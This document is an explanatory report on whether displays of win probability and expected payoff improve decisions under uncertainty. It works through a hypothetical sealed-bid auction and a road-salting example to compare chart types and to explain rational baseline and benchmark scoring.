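# Do Displays of Win Probability and Expected Utility Improve Decisions Under Uncertainty?

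## The calculation that a decision display is meant to replace

A decision display is a chart, table or animation that shows someone facing an uncertain choice how likely the possible outcomes are, or what each action yields on average. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline, 2025) gives the example of Google's AdWords dashboard, which plots predicted clicks and cost per click against the advertiser's bid. Researchers have designed other displays for bus riders deciding when to get to the stop and for gamblers deciding whether to take a bet.

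In decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, the standard procedure is to list the possible outcomes of each action, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and take the action with the highest total. Few people can do this in their heads. Designers intend a display to do part of this calculation for people, which raises the questions of which steps the display makes easier and whether the choice improves.

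### Actions, chances and payoffs

In a decision under uncertainty, a person chooses among several actions without knowing the state of the world, and the action and the state together determine the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The two possible states are rain and no rain. If the walker takes the umbrella, they stay dry but have to carry it. If they leave it at home, they get wet if it rains and stay dry and unburdened if it doesn't.

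A probability distribution gives the probability of every possible state, and the probabilities add up to one. Sometimes the distribution comes with the problem, as in a lottery, but more often people have to supply it themselves. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for known probabilities and "uncertainty" for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a mountaineer who has good weather statistics but still faces uncertainty in Knight's sense, because she must judge whether the statistics apply to the day of her climb. In this report, "uncertainty" covers both cases.

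The expected payoff of an action is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If an action pays the amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

expected payoff = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

*Let's Gamble* (Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley, 2020) compares a 50% chance of $1,000 with a certain $450. The gamble has an expected payoff of $500, which is $50 more than the certain option, although a single gamble pays either $1,000 or nothing.

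### A seller with one rival

Suppose a seller can supply an item at a cost of 85 and has one rival for the sale. Each names a price without seeing the other's, and the lower bidder makes the sale at the price they named. The rival's bids follow a normal distribution with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them fall between 100 and 120. The set-up follows the experiments of Kayongo and colleagues, who gave every participant a cost of 85 and a computer as opponent. The rival's mean and standard deviation, and all the figures computed from them, are hypothetical.

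A seller who loses earns nothing. A seller who wins earns the bid minus 85. Hence

expected payoff = (bid − 85) × probability that the rival bids higher

The second factor is the win probability, which the auction's allocation rule gives for every possible bid. A bid of 100, one standard deviation below the rival's mean, has an 84.1% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 15 × 0.841, or 12.6.

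| Bid | Profit if the bid wins | Win probability | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 97.7% | 4.9 |
| 95 | 10 | 93.3% | 9.3 |
| 100 | 15 | 84.1% | 12.6 |
| 105 | 20 | 69.1% | 13.8 |
| 110 | 25 | 50.0% | 12.5 |
| 115 | 30 | 30.9% | 9.3 |

The best bid in the table is 105, with a win probability of about 69%. To one decimal place the optimum is 104.9, but the difference in expected payoff is negligible. A seller who bids 105 instead of 85 asks for more than the item costs and accepts a lower chance of selling it, which economists call bid shading.

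Small changes in the bid show why the optimum lies there. Raising the bid from 100 to 105 adds 5 to the profit in the 69% of auctions that the seller still wins, an average gain of about 3.5. It also forfeits a profit of 15 in the 15% of auctions that the seller would have won at 100 but loses at 105, an average loss of about 2.2, so the increase is worthwhile. Going from 105 to 110 gains 2.5 on average and loses 3.8, so the seller should stop at 105. Average profit changes fairly little near the peak, and any bid from 100 to 110 earns at least 90% of the maximum. It falls quickly as the bid approaches the seller's cost. A bid of 90 wins almost every time but earns about a third of what 105 earns.

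The same calculation works for a buyer, with the signs reversed. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* gives the example of a bidder for a first edition, who maximises the difference between the book's value to her and her bid, multiplied by the probability that the bid wins. Friedman's *A Competitive-Bidding Strategy* (1956) derived optimum sealed bids from competitors' past bidding patterns and an estimated distribution of the cost of fulfilling the contract. Advertising software now does the calculation and places the bid itself, so it doesn't need the chart that a person making the decision would. In *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020), the algorithm estimates the distribution of the highest competing bid from attributes of the publisher and the user, then submits the bid with the largest expected surplus.

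### When the average is the wrong standard

Expected payoff treats every unit of money as equally valuable. Daniel Bernoulli objected in 1738, using the example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected payoff is 10,000 ducats, but it would be sensible only for a rich man to pay 9,000 for it, because the first few thousand ducats matter far more to a pauper than the next few thousand.

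Expected utility repairs this by averaging what the outcomes are worth to the person. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The outcomes need not be sums of money. In the umbrella example, the chance of rain is 60%, and the walker values being dry and burdened at 5, wet at 0, and dry and free at 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The best action therefore depends on how strongly a person prefers some outcomes to others, as well as on which ones they prefer. A forecaster can chart the chance of rain very well without knowing either of these things about the walker.

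Risk aversion means preferring a surer payoff to a riskier one with a higher expected payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), explains that the theory represents risk aversion with a concave utility function, one that flattens as the amounts grow. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money received. For this person, the even chance of $1,000 has an expected utility of about 15.8, the same as a certain $250, while the certain $450 has a utility of 21.2. Bancilhon and colleagues describe the gamble as the rational choice. That is correct for someone indifferent to risk, who ranks options by expected payoff, but the person with the square-root function should take the $450.

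Risk aversion also moves the best bid in the auction. Kayongo and colleagues use the formula

expected utility = (bid − cost)^(1 − r) ÷ (1 − r) × win probability

where r measures risk aversion and r = 0 gives back the expected payoff. They report that auction experiments typically put r between 0.3 and 0.7. With r = 0.5, which is the square-root case again, the seller's best bid drops from about 105 to just under 101, and the win probability rises to 82%. Across the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7 the best bid runs from about 103 down to 98. A seller at the cautious end gives up about 16% of the expected payoff in return for winning 88% of the time, and makes no mistake in doing so. Bids of 90 lie outside that range. How much of people's actual underbidding comes from risk aversion is an empirical matter.

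Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a concave utility function explains caution well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a coffee drinker who cannot tolerate a second cup with one who would enjoy several but hates to risk a guaranteed cup. Both prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between none and two. Expected utility theory has to represent both with the same concave utility function, although their reasons differ. The economist Matthew Rabin also proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse, at every level of wealth, an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 must also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum, however large. Almost no one is that cautious, so the declining value of money is unlikely to be the only reason people are cautious over small amounts.

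### Good decisions and good luck

The seller who bids 105 will lose about 31 auctions in every 100. If the rival bids 103, the seller earns nothing and could have won with 102, but 105 was still the best bid given what the seller knew. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) apply the same standard to experiments. If a participant takes an umbrella and the simulated day is dry, the experimenter should judge the choice by whether it maximised expected utility given the forecast, not by the weather that followed. The participant must also know how the experimenter will score the choice, since otherwise different people will pursue different goals.

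People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the students had the same information about the odds both times. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 participants and found a larger effect, between about 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was somewhat smaller, but still present, among participants who had said that outcomes should not count.

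Baron and Hershey acknowledge that outcomes are sometimes informative. Someone who does not know the proportion of red cards in a deck can learn about it by drawing cards. A seller who doubts the published distribution can likewise learn from a run of lost auctions. When the distribution is known, as in the example, a seller learns nothing from losing an auction, and one who cuts the next bid because of the loss is reacting to luck.

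Another mistake is to judge a decision by its chance of success. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for transportation officials, rightly warns against grading decisions by their results, but then says that for poker players the correct decision is the one with the highest probability of winning. That holds when every option has the same stakes. In the auction the stakes change with the bid, and considering only the probability of winning would lead the seller to bid 90. Over 100 auctions, a seller who bids 90 can expect to win about 98 times and earn 489, while one who bids 105 can expect to win about 69 times and earn 1,383.

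### Four steps from display to choice

A person using a display has to read the chances from it, form a belief about what will happen, combine that belief with the payoffs, and choose. Performance can suffer at each step. Researchers divide the process in slightly different ways. Kale (2025), in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, divides it into interpreting the display and then valuing the actions with a utility function, and observes that visualisation research has mostly studied interpretation. Hullman and colleagues distinguish between what the person believed beforehand, what the person takes from the display, how the two are combined, and how good the resulting action is.

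For the seller, reading means seeing that a bid of 100 wins 84% of the time. Forming a belief means accepting that figure or adjusting it using other knowledge about the rival. If the display gives the true probabilities directly, an ideal reader has nothing to adjust. Combining means multiplying 84% by 15 and doing the same for the other bids. Choosing means submitting the bid with the largest product, though a seller may see which bid is best and still prefer another.

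How much a mistake matters depends on the step and on the problem. Hullman and colleagues describe a traveller deciding whether to book a flight that may be late. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late, while declining scores −0.5 if it is on time and 0.8 if it is late. With these scores, the traveller should decline whenever the chance of delay exceeds about 36%. A traveller who misreads a 60% chance of delay as 80% still correctly declines, but one who misreads 40% as 30% books when they should decline.

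In the auction, a misreading usually lowers the seller's expected payoff, though perhaps by less than one would guess. A seller who thinks the rival's mean bid is 100 when it is 110, but calculates correctly from there, bids about 99 and has an expected payoff of 12.0, or 87% of the maximum. A seller who reads every probability correctly but does not multiply it by the payoff from winning, and bids 90 because that bid almost always wins, gets 35% of the maximum. A chart of win probabilities leaves that multiplication to the seller, while a chart of expected payoffs does it for them, assuming they are indifferent to risk.

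## What each kind of display shows and the work it leaves to the reader

Kayongo and colleagues compared three displays of the same auctions: a curve of win probabilities, a set of expected-payoff curves, and a coloured grid of expected payoffs. The figures below show each display for the seller with a cost of 85, whose rival's bids have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 10.

### The allocation rule

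The allocation-rule display plots win probability against the bid. In the example, the probability is near 100% for low bids, 84% at a bid of 100, 50% at 110, and 2% at 130.

The win-probability curve is a version of the cumulative distribution function (CDF) plot, which shows the probability that an outcome is at or below each value. The probability that the rival bids 100 or less is 16%. A seller who bids 100 wins if the rival bids higher, so the designer plots the complement, 84%. In an ordinary auction, where the highest bid wins, a buyer would need the CDF itself.

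To find the chance of winning with a particular bid, the seller reads up from the bid to the curve and across to the vertical axis. Finding the best bid takes much longer, because the seller has to subtract 85 from a bid, multiply the result by the win probability, remember the product, and repeat this for enough bids to see where the products peak. The six bids tabulated earlier would take six readings, six subtractions and six multiplications.

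Nothing on the curve marks the best bid of 105. The curve is steepest at 110, the rival's average, and levels off below about 90, where winning is almost certain. The best bid also depends on the seller's cost, which the chart does not show. For the same curve, a seller with a cost of 50 should bid about 98, and one with a cost of 100 about 111.

### Utility curves

Utility curves plot expected payoff against the bid, with one line for each type of seller. Kayongo and colleagues drew lines for hypothetical sellers with costs of 50, 75 and 100. Each line is at zero when the bid equals the cost, rises to a peak, and falls back towards zero as winning becomes unlikely. The peaks are at bids of about 98, 102 and 111. A seller with a cost of 75 only has to find the peak of the right line and read the bid off the axis.

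The display has no line for a seller with a cost of 85, who must interpolate between the lines for 75 and 100. A cost of 85 is two-fifths of the way from 75 to 100, and the bid two-fifths of the way between the two peaks is 105.8. The optimal bid is 104.9, because the best bid does not rise in a straight line with cost, but bidding 105.8 lowers the expected payoff by less than half a percent. Cruder methods also do fairly well. Bidding at the peak for a cost of 75 earns 97% of the maximum expected payoff, and bidding at the peak for a cost of 100 earns about 85%.

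The seller has to ignore the differences in height between the peaks. The line for a cost of 50 peaks at 42.5 and the line for a cost of 100 at only 5.1, but sellers cannot move to a higher line by changing their bids.

### The utility heatmap

A utility heatmap is a grid with sellers' costs along one side and bids along the other. The colour of each cell shows the expected payoff for that combination. Kayongo and colleagues used steps of ten from 50 to 150 in both directions, which makes 121 cells. These are the payoffs behind the cells that matter most to the seller in the example:

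| Cost | Bid 90 | Bid 100 | Bid 110 | Bid 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9.8 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| 90 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 4.8 |

The best bid on the grid is 100 for a cost of 80 and 110 for a cost of 90, so a seller with a cost of 85 should bid between the two. The midpoint, 105, is almost exactly right, partly by luck, because the grid rounds the true optima for those two costs, 103.4 and 106.7, outwards by similar amounts.

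The heatmap's reference points for cost (80 and 90) are closer together than those of the utility curves (75 and 100), but it shows bids only in steps of ten. The seller also has to judge payoffs by colour. On a scale from zero to the grid's highest payoff of 42, the cells worth 16.8 and 15.0 differ by about 4% of the scale. If the scale also covers losses from bidding below cost, that percentage is smaller.

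### Displays of the rival's bids

Many common formats would show the seller the distribution of the rival's bids but not the win probability. The seller would have to work out that probability before doing everything the allocation rule requires.

A density plot shows the distribution as a curve, here a bell centred on 110, and areas under the curve represent probabilities. The win probability of a bid of 100 is the share of the area to the right of 100. Fygenson, Bertini and Padilla (2026) point out in *Croissant Charts* that the reader must pick out the relevant slice and judge what fraction of the whole it is, which is hard when the slice has a curved edge. The reader can't use the curve's height instead, because it is the same at 100 and at 120, where the win probabilities are 84% and 16%.

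When several densities share a chart, narrow distributions are much taller than wide ones, so designers who are short of space sometimes draw them all at the same height. A slice's share of the area under its own curve still gives the correct probability, but equal areas under different curves no longer mean equal probabilities. Violin plots show the density as the width of a shape, and gradient plots show it as the opacity of a band.

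An interval reduces the distribution to a range. The central 95% of the rival's bids fall between 90.4 and 129.6, so the seller can see that a bid of 90 is very likely to win, but the range alone does not give the chance of winning with 105. A reader who knows the bids are normally distributed can work out the mean from the midpoint and the standard deviation from the width, and then calculate the probability, but few people would do this. The designer also has to say what the range means. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) notes that the same error bar can stand for a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% confidence interval.

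Kay and colleagues introduced the quantile dotplot, which lets readers count dots instead of judging areas. The designer divides the distribution into equally likely parts, places one dot for each, and stacks dots that lie close together. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. In the example, 17 of the 20 dots lie above a bid of 100, which gives a win probability of 85%. The exact value is 84.1%.

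This rounding does little harm. A seller who did every multiplication using only the dots would bid about 105.5 and lose roughly 0.1% of the maximum expected payoff. More dots show the distribution in more detail but are harder to count, especially in the middle, where they pile up.

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw from the distribution. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) showed each frame for 400 milliseconds and let viewers pause or step through the frames. The seller would see one possible rival bid at a time and could estimate the win probability from the share of frames in which the rival bid is above their own.

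Animated displays of possible outcomes require viewers to combine many frames in their heads, and they show only a limited sample. After 20 frames, or eight seconds, a viewer who counted every win for a bid of 100 would still have an estimate of the win probability with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) reduced this sampling error by animating 20 evenly spaced quantiles in a repeating loop, so anyone who watches the full loop sees the same values as in a 20-dot plot.

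The animation is most useful when several uncertain quantities matter at once. A seller with two rivals could count the frames in which both bid higher. With a separate density plot for each rival, the seller would have to multiply two win probabilities, and the result would be correct only if the rivals bid independently.

| Display | What the seller reads directly | What the seller still has to work out |
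|---|---|---|
| Allocation rule | Win probability of any bid | Margin × win probability for many bids, and which product is largest |
| Utility curves | Best bid for costs of 50, 75 and 100 | A bid between the peaks for 75 and 100 |
| Utility heatmap | Best bid, in steps of ten, for costs in steps of ten | A bid between the best cells for 80 and 90 |
| Density plot | Where the rival's bids are concentrated | The area above each bid, then the same products |
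| 95% interval | The range of most rival bids | The shape of the distribution, the win probabilities, then the products |
| Quantile dotplot | The number of dots above a bid | The fraction of dots, then the products |
| Hypothetical outcome plot | One possible rival bid at a time | The share of frames above a bid, then the products |

### Equal information, unequal work

Some of these displays contain the same information. At a bid of 105, the utility curve for a cost of 75 has a height of 20.7. Dividing this by the margin of 30 gives the win probability, 69%. A reader could repeat the division at other bids to redraw the allocation rule from the utility curves. The heatmap gives probabilities only at every tenth bid, but someone who knows that the rival's bids are normally distributed could reconstruct the whole curve from two of those probabilities.

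Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence between representations. Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. Larkin and Simon give the example of a table of coordinates and a graph of the same points. People readily recognise a smooth curve or a maximum in the graph that they would miss in the table.

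The allocation rule and the utility curves contain the same information, but they make different questions easy to answer. A seller can read the chance of selling at 105 directly from the allocation rule but has to divide to get it from a utility curve. The utility curves are much quicker for working out what to bid.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, show how to separate the two kinds of difference. In their hypothetical example, someone must decide each day whether to salt a car park. Failing to salt before a frost loses 100 points, and salting when there is no frost loses 10. The forecast low always has a mean of 5°C, but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, so the chance of frost ranges from 0.6% to 15.9%. An ideal decision maker salts when that chance exceeds about 9%, which happens when the standard deviation is 4 or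 5 degrees.

This ideal reader loses an average of 5.69 points a day with an interval, a gradient plot or a hypothetical outcome plot, because each format reveals the standard deviation. A reader shown only the mean sees 5°C every day, never salts, and loses 7.96 points, the same as with no forecast. Extra information could therefore explain why real people might do better with an interval or a gradient plot than with the mean, but not why they might do better with a gradient plot than with an interval. The calculation assumes that the hypothetical outcome plot, which is animated, describes the distribution completely, so the result for that format holds only for viewers who watch enough frames.

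How much work a display leaves also depends on who is reading it. Larkin and Simon give the example of an open file in chess, a line of empty squares leading towards the opponent. An expert sees the line at once, while a beginner sees only separate empty squares.

On a graph of the allocation rule, which gives the win probability at each bid, the expected payoff of a bid is the area of a rectangle under the curve. The rectangle's base runs from the seller's cost to the bid, and its top right corner is on the curve, so its base is the margin and its height is the win probability. The best bid has the largest rectangle. A reader who knows this can compare areas instead of multiplying, but the areas for bids of 100, 105 and 110 differ by no more than 10%, which is hard to judge by eye.

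### Cognitive fit

The information-systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 that a display helps when its form matches the operation the task requires. She called this cognitive fit. It lets people solve a problem without first transforming their mental picture of it, she argues in a passage quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*. If the display doesn't fit the task, they have to translate, which takes time and makes mistakes more likely. The idea builds on Simon's approach to problem solving, according to *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, a recent paper on decision trees and tables.

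Vessey and Galletta tested the theory in *Cognitive Fit* (1991), using a year of bank deposits and withdrawals. In a spatial task, people had to find the month with the greatest difference between deposits and withdrawals, and in a symbolic task, they had to look up the exact amounts for particular months (tasks described in Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues, *Decision making with visualizations*, 2018). They did the spatial task faster with a graph and the symbolic task faster with a table. Urbaczewski and Koivisto got similar results on a mobile device in *The Importance of Cognitive Fit in Mobile Information Systems*, but when they added other common tasks, fit mattered much less than crowding on the screen and the difficulty of entering text.

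For the auction, the theory favours displays of expected payoff, because the seller is looking for a maximum, which appears as a peak on a utility curve. The allocation rule would better serve a seller who wants to know the chance of being left with unsold stock.

This prediction goes somewhat beyond what Vessey and Galletta tested, because their tasks involved no uncertainty and the answers were already in the data. Padilla and colleagues observe that research on fit between displays and tasks has compared only broad categories, such as spatial and symbolic, and that it is unclear how to predict fit within them. The allocation rule and the utility curves are both graphs, so those categories do not distinguish them. The relevant difference is that only the utility curves plot the quantity the seller is trying to maximise.

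### What a designer must know to show payoffs

A designer who charts expected payoffs has to decide whose payoffs to show. The ideal display for the seller in the example would be a single curve for a cost of 85, so that the seller wouldn't need to interpolate. But sellers usually keep their costs private, and in the auctions that interest Kayongo and colleagues, the organiser is trying to infer those costs from the bids. If the chart shows several hypothetical sellers instead, the designer doesn't need to know the real seller's cost, but the seller has to work out where their cost falls among those shown.

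The designer also has to assume an attitude to risk. Despite their names, the utility curves and the heatmap show expected payoff, so their peaks mark the best bid only for a seller who is indifferent to risk. The best bid for the seller with the square-root utility function is just under 101, which makes the auction worth as much to that seller as a guaranteed payment of 10.7. Bidding 105, where the utility curves peak, reduces this value to 9.6, a loss of about 10%.

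The designer could add curves for other attitudes to risk, but three costs and three attitudes already make nine lines. Sellers would also need to know their own attitude to risk, and few people could express it as a number.

The allocation rule avoids both difficulties because the same curve is correct for every seller, whatever their cost and however cautious they are, if the designer has the rival's distribution right.

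The same problem arises wherever people value mistakes differently. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for diagnosing breast cancer that treats a missed cancer as 100 times worse than a false alarm. With that ratio, the system should report cancer whenever the probability of cancer exceeds about 1%. With a ratio of 10 to 1, the threshold would be about 9%. A patient with a 5% chance of cancer would therefore get a report of cancer under the first ratio but not the second.

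In Kale and colleagues' task, participants could pay $1 million for a new player to improve their chance of winning $3.17 million. Their chance without the player was 50%, so hiring was worthwhile on average only if it raised the chance above 81.5%. Doubling the prize would lower that threshold to about 66% without changing the charts of predicted scores, so participants had to account for the stakes themselves.

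Kay and colleagues designed a display for bus riders that showed the distribution of arrival times. They had considered showing when to leave, which riders most wanted to know, but decided against it, partly because the app would have needed each rider's plans and walking time to the stop. With a 50-dot plot, a rider who is willing to miss the bus 3 times in 50 counts three dots from the left and aims to be at the stop by the time the third dot marks, and can count fewer dots when going to an important meeting.

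## How to measure whether a display improved a decision

A bus rider who likes a quantile dotplot, feels sure of what it shows and counts the dots correctly can still leave home at the wrong time. To find out whether the display helped, researchers have to score the departure time and compare that score with a benchmark.

### Satisfaction, confidence and reading accuracy

Satisfaction ratings record whether people like a display. A seller might prefer the allocation rule because one smooth curve is easier to take in than three, even though the seller must still do all the multiplication. The seller sees at once that the chart is tidy but may never learn whether it led to a better bid, since one auction reveals little about whether 90 or 105 was wise. *In Pursuit of Error* (Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that people are poor judges of their own judgment under uncertainty,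 so asking them whether a display helped is unreliable.

Confidence ratings are also hard to interpret. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A display that makes a task much easier could therefore raise accuracy far more than confidence. Experience and extra information can raise confidence without a comparable gain in accuracy. More confidence is not always better, either. If bus arrival times vary widely, a good display should leave riders less sure when the bus will come.

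Researchers measure reading accuracy by asking people for a probability or a value and comparing the answer with the true one. This is somewhat useful because people who misread the chances are less likely to act on them well. But people can also read the chances correctly and still choose badly, like the seller who bids 90 because that bid almost always wins. Dimara and Stasko (2021), in *A Critical Reflection on Visualization Research*, cite an experiment in which people who answered a comparison question correctly failed an almost identical question framed as a decision.

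A chart can also overemphasize a small difference. *Evaluating Visualization Decision-Making with Cognitive Models* (Bancilhon, Padilla and Ottley) discusses a bar chart of one-year survival for an 80-year-old with prostate cancer, which shows 100% with surgery and 96% with conservative management. Bars make quantities easy to compare, but here they may draw attention to a minor gap when the patient has much else to consider.

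### What researchers have measured

Hullman, Qiao and colleagues surveyed 86 user studies of uncertainty displays, published between 1987 and 2018. They traced 372 "evaluation paths" through these studies, each running from the effect the researchers hoped for to the way they analysed the responses. These are some of the effects they counted:

| Intended effect | Paths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate answers | 134 | 36% |
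| Greater satisfaction | 38 | 10.2% |
| Faster judgments | 37 | 9.9% |
| Greater confidence | 24 | 6.5% |
| Decisions closer to a rational standard | 14 | 3.8% |

Even when participants made a decision, researchers judged it by accuracy about twice as often as by decision quality. Only 26% of the paths included a comparison with a display that omitted uncertainty. The other studies could rank uncertainty displays against each other but could not show that any of them was better than omitting the uncertainty.

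Dimara and Stasko reviewed 85 papers that presented a visualisation technique or system and mentioned decision making in the title or abstract. Five reported a quantitative evaluation with a decision task, and three reported a qualitative one. Dimara and Stasko consider the test of FinVis, a financial-planning tool, perhaps the most rigorous. People using FinVis made better portfolio decisions than people who had the same information in a table.

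Both surveys are several years old, and Kayongo and colleagues point to more recent experiments that pay people according to their decisions. But *Towards Understanding Decision Problems As a Goal of Visualization Design* (2025) still describes decision-making as "underexplored and ambiguously defined" in the field. Some researchers now collect several measures in the same study. In *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), participants made 12 choices about whether to salt a road, gave their confidence in each, and then rated their trust in the forecasts. Measuring these separately lets researchers see whether a display that people trust also leads them to choose well.

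### The rational baseline and benchmark

Wu and colleagues construct a scale for scoring decision quality by imagining that an ideal decision maker takes part in the same experiment as the participants. To do this, they need to know five things about the experiment: the possible states of the world (θ), the actions participants can take (a), the scoring rule S(a, θ), the display (v), and how often each display occurs together with each state.

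The rational baseline is the score of an ideal decision maker who knows how the experimenter generates cases but does not see the display. All cases look alike to this person, who can do no better than take the same action every time:

R₀ = maxₐ E[S(a, θ)]

Here E stands for the average over all cases, and maxₐ means that the person takes the action with the highest average.

The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision maker who also sees the display. This person works out the probability of each state given the display, using Bayes' rule, and takes the best action for that display:

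R_V = E[maxₐ E[S(a, θ) | v]]

The inner average covers only the cases with display v, and the outer one covers all the displays. The difference between the two scores is the value of information:

Δ = R_V − R₀

Nobody who sees the same display can beat the benchmark on average, so Δ is the most that looking at the display can add. When an experiment compares displays that contain different amounts of information, Wu and colleagues set the scale by the highest benchmark and report how far each display's benchmark falls below it as information loss.

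An experimenter can calculate all of these quantities before recruiting participants. Other researchers have since used them to study explanations of AI predictions, in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), and how people decide which noisy estimates to measure again, in *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024).

### The salting example in full

The earlier car-park example shows how to calculate these quantities. The forecast low has a mean of 5°C and a standard deviation of 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, all equally common. The penalty is 100 points for failing to salt before a frost and 10 points for salting needlessly.

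If p is the probability of frost, the expected score is −100p without salt and −10(1 − p) with it. These are equal when p = 1/11, or about 9.1%, and salting is better when p is higher. Wu and colleagues round this threshold to 0.1, which makes no difference here because none of the four probabilities lies between 9.1% and 10%.

| Standard deviation | Chance of frost | Expected score without salt | Expected score with salt | Best action |
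|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62% | −0.62 | −9.94 | Don't salt |
| 3 | 4.78% | −4.78 | −9.52 | Don't salt |
| 4 | 10.56% | −10.56 | −8.94 | Salt |
| 5 | 15.87% | −15.87 | −8.41 | Salt |
| Average | 7.96% | −7.96 | −9.20 | Don't salt |

Without the display, the ideal decision maker knows only that the average chance of frost is 7.96%. Never salting scores −7.96 and always salting scores −9.20, so the rational baseline is −7.96.

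With a display that reveals the standard deviation, the ideal decision maker takes the better action in each row. The rational benchmark is the average of the four scores:

R_V = (−0.62 − 4.78 − 8.94 − 8.41) ÷ 4 = −5.69

The value of information is therefore −5.69 − (−7.96) = 2.27 points per decision. All of it comes from the days when the display changes the action. With a standard deviation of 2 or 3, the reader leaves the car park unsalted, as they would have without the display. With a standard deviation of 4, salting saves about 1.6 points, and with 5 it saves about 7.5, so more than four-fifths of the total comes from the riskiest quarter of the days.

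Wu and colleagues then suppose that the experimenter pays $1 per decision plus one cent per point. Because the scores are negative, the points reduce the payment. An ideal participant would earn an average of $0.920 per decision by ignoring the display and $0.943 by using it perfectly, a gain of only 2.5%. A participant who finds the display tiresome loses very little by ignoring it, and the experimenter might then wrongly conclude that people can't use it.

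### Why "95% of optimal" means little without a baseline

Researchers often report the share of optimal payoff, which is the expected payoff of the chosen action divided by that of the best action. In the salting example, someone who never looks at the forecast and never salts receives 97.6% of the optimal payoff.

That figure depends heavily on the fixed payment. If the experimenter pays 10 cents per decision instead of $1, the same behaviour earns 2.0 cents against an optimum of 4.3 cents, or about 47%. Adding a constant to every payment changes the ratio but not the differences between scores. Wu and colleagues therefore measure how far a score rises from the baseline towards the benchmark. On that scale, a person who never looks and never salts is at zero under either pay rule.

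The share of optimal payoff needs a baseline even in the seller's auction, which has no fixed payment. Suppose the rival's mean bid is 100 in half the auctions and 120 in the other half, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. A seller with a cost of 85 who sees the right distribution each time can average about 14.4 per auction. A seller who knows only that the two kinds of auction are equally common can bid 108 every time and average about 12.6, or 87% of the optimum, without looking at any display. In a bus experiment that Wu and colleagues reanalysed, always getting to the stop at the same well-chosen time earned between 90% and 96% of the optimum.

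### Belief loss and optimisation loss

The behavioural score, B, is the average score of the participants' actual choices. If B exceeds the rational baseline by more than chance would explain, the participants must have learned something useful from the display. A score below the baseline is not enough to tell whether they learned anything, because people can take in information and use it badly.

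A participant could recognise the four standard deviations perfectly but have the rule backwards, salting when the standard deviation is 2 or 3 and not when it is 4 or 5. This person would score −11.47, far below the baseline and below the −8.58 of someone who flips a coin. Yet an assistant who watched this participant and did the opposite would score −5.69, the best possible result, which nobody could do by watching the coin flipper.

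Wu and colleagues capture this difference with the calibrated behavioural score. They imagine an ideal decision maker who sees the participants' choices instead of the display, knows how often frost follows each choice, and responds in the best way:

R_B = E[maxₐ E[S(a, θ) | participant's choice]]

The calibrated score always lies between the baseline and the benchmark. It splits the gap between the participants and the benchmark into two losses, which Wu and colleagues express as shares of the value of information:

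belief loss = (R_V − R_B) ÷ Δ

optimisation loss = (R_B − B) ÷ Δ

Belief loss is the part that arises because the responses don't distinguish cases that the display distinguishes. Optimisation loss is the part that remains because people don't choose the best action given the information in their responses. These are the figures for some hypothetical participants:

| Participant | Behavioural score | Calibrated score | Belief loss | Optimisation loss |
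|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the display perfectly | −5.69 | −5.69 | 0% | 0% |
| Never salts | −7.96 | −7.96 | 100% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | −8.58 | −7.96 | 100% | 27% |
| Has the rule backwards | −11.47 | −5.69 | 0% | 255% |
| Salts unless the standard deviation is 2 | −6.88 | −6.88 | 52% | 0% |

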